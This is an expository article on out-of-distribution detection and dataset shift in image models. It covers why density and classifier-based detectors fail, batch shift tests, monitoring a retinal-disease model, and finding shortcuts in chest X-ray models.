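Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They report the density the model assigns to pictures in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in each picture, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number is about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. A detector that flags low densities would flag the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

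Two other designs of generative model had the same problem. Glow also had it when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density than house numbers, so the problem did not occur in every direction.

They explain this mainly by the spread of the data. Pixel values in the house-number images have a similar average to those in CIFAR-10 but vary less. In Zhang and Wischik's example, the numbers bunched around the mean had a high density for the same reason. The mathematical analysis covers only a simplified version of Glow.

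A more general explanation comes from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to

p(x|OOD) / p(x)

A density model estimates only the denominator, p(x), which is the density of the training data. In one of their examples, the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −2 is rare in the training data but much rarer in the OOD data, so a good detector would not flag it. A detector that flags values with low training density would, and its AUC is 0.86 even if its estimate of p(x) is perfect. Flagging high values instead gives an AUC of 0.92, the best possible.

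A better density model is not always better at detecting out-of-distribution images. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features worse, it detected these images better.

Zhang and Wischik argue that the ratio of the two densities is the principled score, not just a fix for a failed method. But the ratio requires an estimate of p(x|OOD), so someone has to choose data to represent future inputs. A poor choice could make the detector miss the shift that matters.

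### Why classifiers make unreliable detectors

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to detectors built on classifiers. Low confidence means no label gets a high probability, and a large distance means the input's features are unusual. Neither is the same as the input coming from a different distribution. A classifier learns features that separate the classes it was trained on, and these features may not distinguish a new class from the old ones.

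For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks classified about 95% of new pictures from those classes correctly. It was then tested with pictures of dogs, which it had not been trained on. The features it had learned for cats also fitted dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

Sometimes the network has the right features, but the detector gives them too little weight. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD collection. The AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, directions chosen for one collection could make detection worse on another, so a developer would need to know what kind of OOD input to expect.

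A model can have low confidence on in-distribution images and high confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable even though the photographs are in-distribution. Confidence-based detectors separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUC of only about 0.6. Models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are OOD, as about ordinary photographs. With the threshold set to let 95% of ordinary images pass, confidence-based detectors missed over 60% of OOD images on average across 14 models and several OOD collections.

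Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- Training a network to be uncertain about a set of extra images improved the detection of most new kinds of object. But it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of objects that the network already knew.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to its training examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which resembled the porcupines it had learned as a normal class.
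- Larger models trained on more data did better. Still, even with examples of both kinds of image to learn from, a simple classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult OOD collection using the features of a very large model.

### How far the criticism goes

Detectors do not always fail as badly as they did in these experiments. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors on scanned documents. For each of four document types, such as memos and résumés, Balachandran trained networks without that type and measured how well a detector could pick it out. The Mahalanobis distance had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94, which could be useful in practice.

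An earlier version of the test had made another detector look much worse. Its AUC for memos was 0.326, so it rated memos as more typical than the other documents. The supposedly unfamiliar memos had been among the documents used to train the network and fit the detector. After Balachandran removed them and trained again, the AUC rose to 0.911. This mistake does not seem to be common in standard tests. A check of 24 pairs of image collections flagged one pair, which Balachandran attributes to the two collections being hard to tell apart.

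Balachandran presents these results as complementary to those of Li and colleagues, and part of the study supports their argument. It measured how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. These changes contained enough information for a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples of normal and OOD inputs, to separate the two with AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00. No detector that had seen only normal inputs performed as well.

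Results also vary between fields. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. The best family of detectors averaged an AUC of 0.553, even though the researchers picked its best member for each test.

### New objects, new scanners and new patients

Most benchmarks for OOD detectors test them on new kinds of object, such as dogs for a model trained only on cats and trucks. People would usually notice these too. A detector can do well on such a benchmark and still miss a change of medical scanner, where the images show the same organs and diseases as before.

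Li and colleagues point out that making a model robust to changes in its images conflicts with detecting those changes. Developers want a model to give the same answer when an image is slightly noisier or comes from another machine, but the better they succeed, the less the model's answers reveal about such changes. The features of many medical models do contain traces of the hospital an image came from, so a distance-based detector might respond to a new scanner. However, its score on detecting pictures of dogs is not evidence that it will.

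A change in how common a disease is is harder to detect, because each new image could have come from the training data. Suppose the share of a hospital's patients with pneumonia rises from 1% to 34%. An out-of-distribution detector flags 5% of X-rays without pneumonia and 8% of those with it. The total share flagged rises only from 5.0% to 6.0%, and 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia go unflagged. Someone counting the flags would need about 4,000 X-rays to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

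### Comparing batches of inputs

There are better ways to compare many inputs at once than to count flags. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested methods that compare a batch of new images with images known to come from the training distribution. The most successful one works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on both sets of images and record the probability it gives to each label.
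2. For each label, compare the two sets of probabilities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the cut-off at which the shares of images below it differ most. If 40% of the old images but 65% of the new ones get a probability below 0.1 for "cat", and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the test statistic is 0.25.
3. Calculate how often a gap that large would arise by chance if nothing had changed (the p-value).
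4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of labels. The division keeps false alarms below about 5% even though the method makes several comparisons.

The method needs no labels for the new images. Rabanser and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures after making various changes. The table shows how often it detected some of these changes, averaged over versions that affected between 10% and 100% of the relevant images.

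| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong rotation, shifting and zooming** | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| **Very faint noise** | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| **Some or all images of one class removed** | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| **Average over all the changes tested** | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Removing a class, like the rise in pneumonia, changes only how common the labels are. The method could detect this kind of shift in principle, but it usually missed it with 1,000 images.

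They also tried training a new network to tell old images from new ones, as Liu and He did with their collections. This detected only 21% of changes with batches of 100 images, but it caught up as the batches grew.

### Monitoring a model for eye disease

That approach did best in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), which used 130,486 retinal photographs from California. The researchers trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes, then simulated its use on only one group of patients or images. For example, a company might test its product at many hospitals and then sell it mostly to clinics with poorer cameras. All the new images would resemble some of the old ones, so a search for unusual images would not reveal the change.

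The stakes could be high, because the model caught between 50% and 79% of serious cases, depending on the ethnic group. The 50% figure is uncertain because it comes from a group with only 261 test images, most of which presumably showed no serious disease.

The table gives a network's detection rates for tests with different numbers of further images. The network was trained on 1,000 images to tell the original mix from the new one.

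| What the new images have in common | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients have other eye diseases too** | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| **Patients belong to one ethnic group** | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| **Image quality is only adequate** | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| **Patients are women** | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rates for women were no better than the false-alarm rate of 5%. Specialists cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the network needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. Ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect than Latin American patients, who made up most of it. Images too poor to interpret, which were absent from the original data, were the easiest to detect, and 100 training images and about 50 test images from each source were enough.

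These rates are probably higher than a company would see in practice, because each simulated shift replaced the whole mix with one group. When Koch and colleagues made poorer images only somewhat more common, the detection rate fell. A company also has to collect enough new images to run the test, so some patients will receive results from the model before anyone detects the shift.

### Why a detected shift may be harmless

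A batch test shows that the inputs have changed, but the change may not make the model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, with half of the viewing angles for training and the other half for testing. Their method detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They even found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, where the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and this shift didn't reduce accuracy either.

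Similarly, in the retinal study, the model caught 66% of serious cases in both women and men, so missing a shift towards women would have made little difference. A shift towards patients with other eye diseases was easy to detect. The model caught a higher share of serious cases in these patients, 82%, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 90% compared with 94% for all patients.

To find out whether a shift is harmful, someone usually has to label some of the new images and check the model's answers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the images that a network most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, labeling 0.1% to 1% of the images this way gave a good estimate of accuracy. The estimate is cautious because the model probably makes the most errors on those images.

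False alarms take up staff time too. A hospital that runs an independent test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. After an alarm, the hospital investigates the cause before deciding whether to change anything.

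### Editing X-rays to see what a model uses

Detectors and batch tests look for changes in the inputs, while other tests look for the shortcuts that make a model vulnerable to such changes. External validation and images with the organ removed have exposed some of these shortcuts, but an image with an organ removed is unlike any real X-ray. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an image generator to add one finding, such as fluid around the lungs, to a real X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy.

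Two radiology readers each examined 400 edited X-rays. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For the six conditions that the researchers later used, the readers found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of cases.

Cooke and colleagues then added signs of disease to X-rays that showed none and gave the edited images to four existing models. If a model recognises each condition by its own signs, adding a lung mass should not make it predict a hernia. All four models changed their predictions for conditions that the researchers had not added. Even in Ark+, which did this least, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. This suggests that the models partly respond to general signs of illness.

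Part of the effect may be legitimate, because the edits sometimes changed more than was requested. When asked to add fluid in the lungs, the generator also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases, and it did so in 35% to 50% of cases for the other conditions. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in those images is correct. The generator could also leave faint traces, like those that let Zhang and colleagues' contrast network recognise synthetic X-rays. The edits changed brightness only in the expected parts of the image, which is some evidence against such traces, but a brightness check might miss them.

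Cooke and colleagues next trained a model on real and edited X-rays together. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same NIH collection.

| Test | Real X-rays only | Real and edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia, NIH** | 0.678 | 0.746 |
| **Pneumonia, Spanish hospital** | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| **Hernia, NIH** | 0.820 | 0.922 |
| **Hernia, Spanish hospital** | 0.784 | 0.898 |
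| **Lung mass, Spanish hospital** | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The improvement for hernias carried over to the Spanish hospital, but most of the improvement for pneumonia did not. The new model also tended to miss one condition when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one condition. This new shortcut had replaced the old one, and it would harm patients with several diseases.

### Searching embeddings for shortcuts

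Editing works only if someone can describe the feature to change. Another approach is to search a model's embeddings for information that it should not need. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines over 20 methods for this. They look for signs that the embeddings E reveal an attribute A, such as the patient's sex, beyond what the diagnosis Y already reveals:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here I is the mutual information, which is zero if the embeddings say nothing more about the attribute once the diagnosis is known.

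The researchers first tested 12 methods on artificial embeddings. Three of them always reported a shortcut, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to report a shortcut produced no false positives, but it missed a weak shortcut that only five methods reported. Those five probably include the three that always report one, so only two informative methods may have detected the weak shortcut.

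The researchers used 13 methods to look for sex, age and race in chest X-rays. Between six and eight of them detected the patient's sex in embeddings of one American collection. Three of the 13 methods were unreliable, and without them the count falls to between three and five out of ten. On another collection, only two or three of those ten methods detected sex. The evidence is therefore weaker than the original counts suggest. Even strong evidence would not show that the model uses the patient's sex for the diagnosis, as Glocker and colleagues argued about race.

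The search also needs a record of the attribute, so a hospital that never recorded which scanner took each image cannot check the scanner this way. Some methods for removing shortcuts have the same limit. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) reports the best results from combining balanced training data with training the network to separate features of the disease from those of the misleading attribute. Both steps require labels for that attribute, so someone must already suspect it.

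In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. The lack of a reported shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

### Signs outside the image

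Staff often know about a change before any software could detect it. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for changes in technology, in the patient population and in people's behaviour. A new scanner, a software update and an influx of patients from another clinic are all reasons to check a model, and staff can notice them without judging any images.

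The COVID-19 pandemic provided several examples. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had to be switched off because the patient population had changed. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes models that relied on diagnosis codes and became less accurate from 2020, after new codes were introduced. Each patient's record could look normal to a doctor who knew the new codes.

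These signs would also have helped with some of the shortcuts in chest X-rays. For example, an equipment list would have shown Zech and colleagues that Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different machines.

But many changes of this kind are harmless, and some harmful ones leave no obvious sign. A manufacturer may change its image processing in a routine update, or the mix of patients may drift slowly over several years. Someone who knows about a new scanner may not know that a model depends on the old one. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee that includes people who understand the model and people who understand how the hospital uses it. They also advise hospitals to work with the developers on a checklist and regular monitoring. When the radiology department orders a new scanner, for example, the committee could have the model tested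 on labelled images from it before doctors rely on the model's answers.
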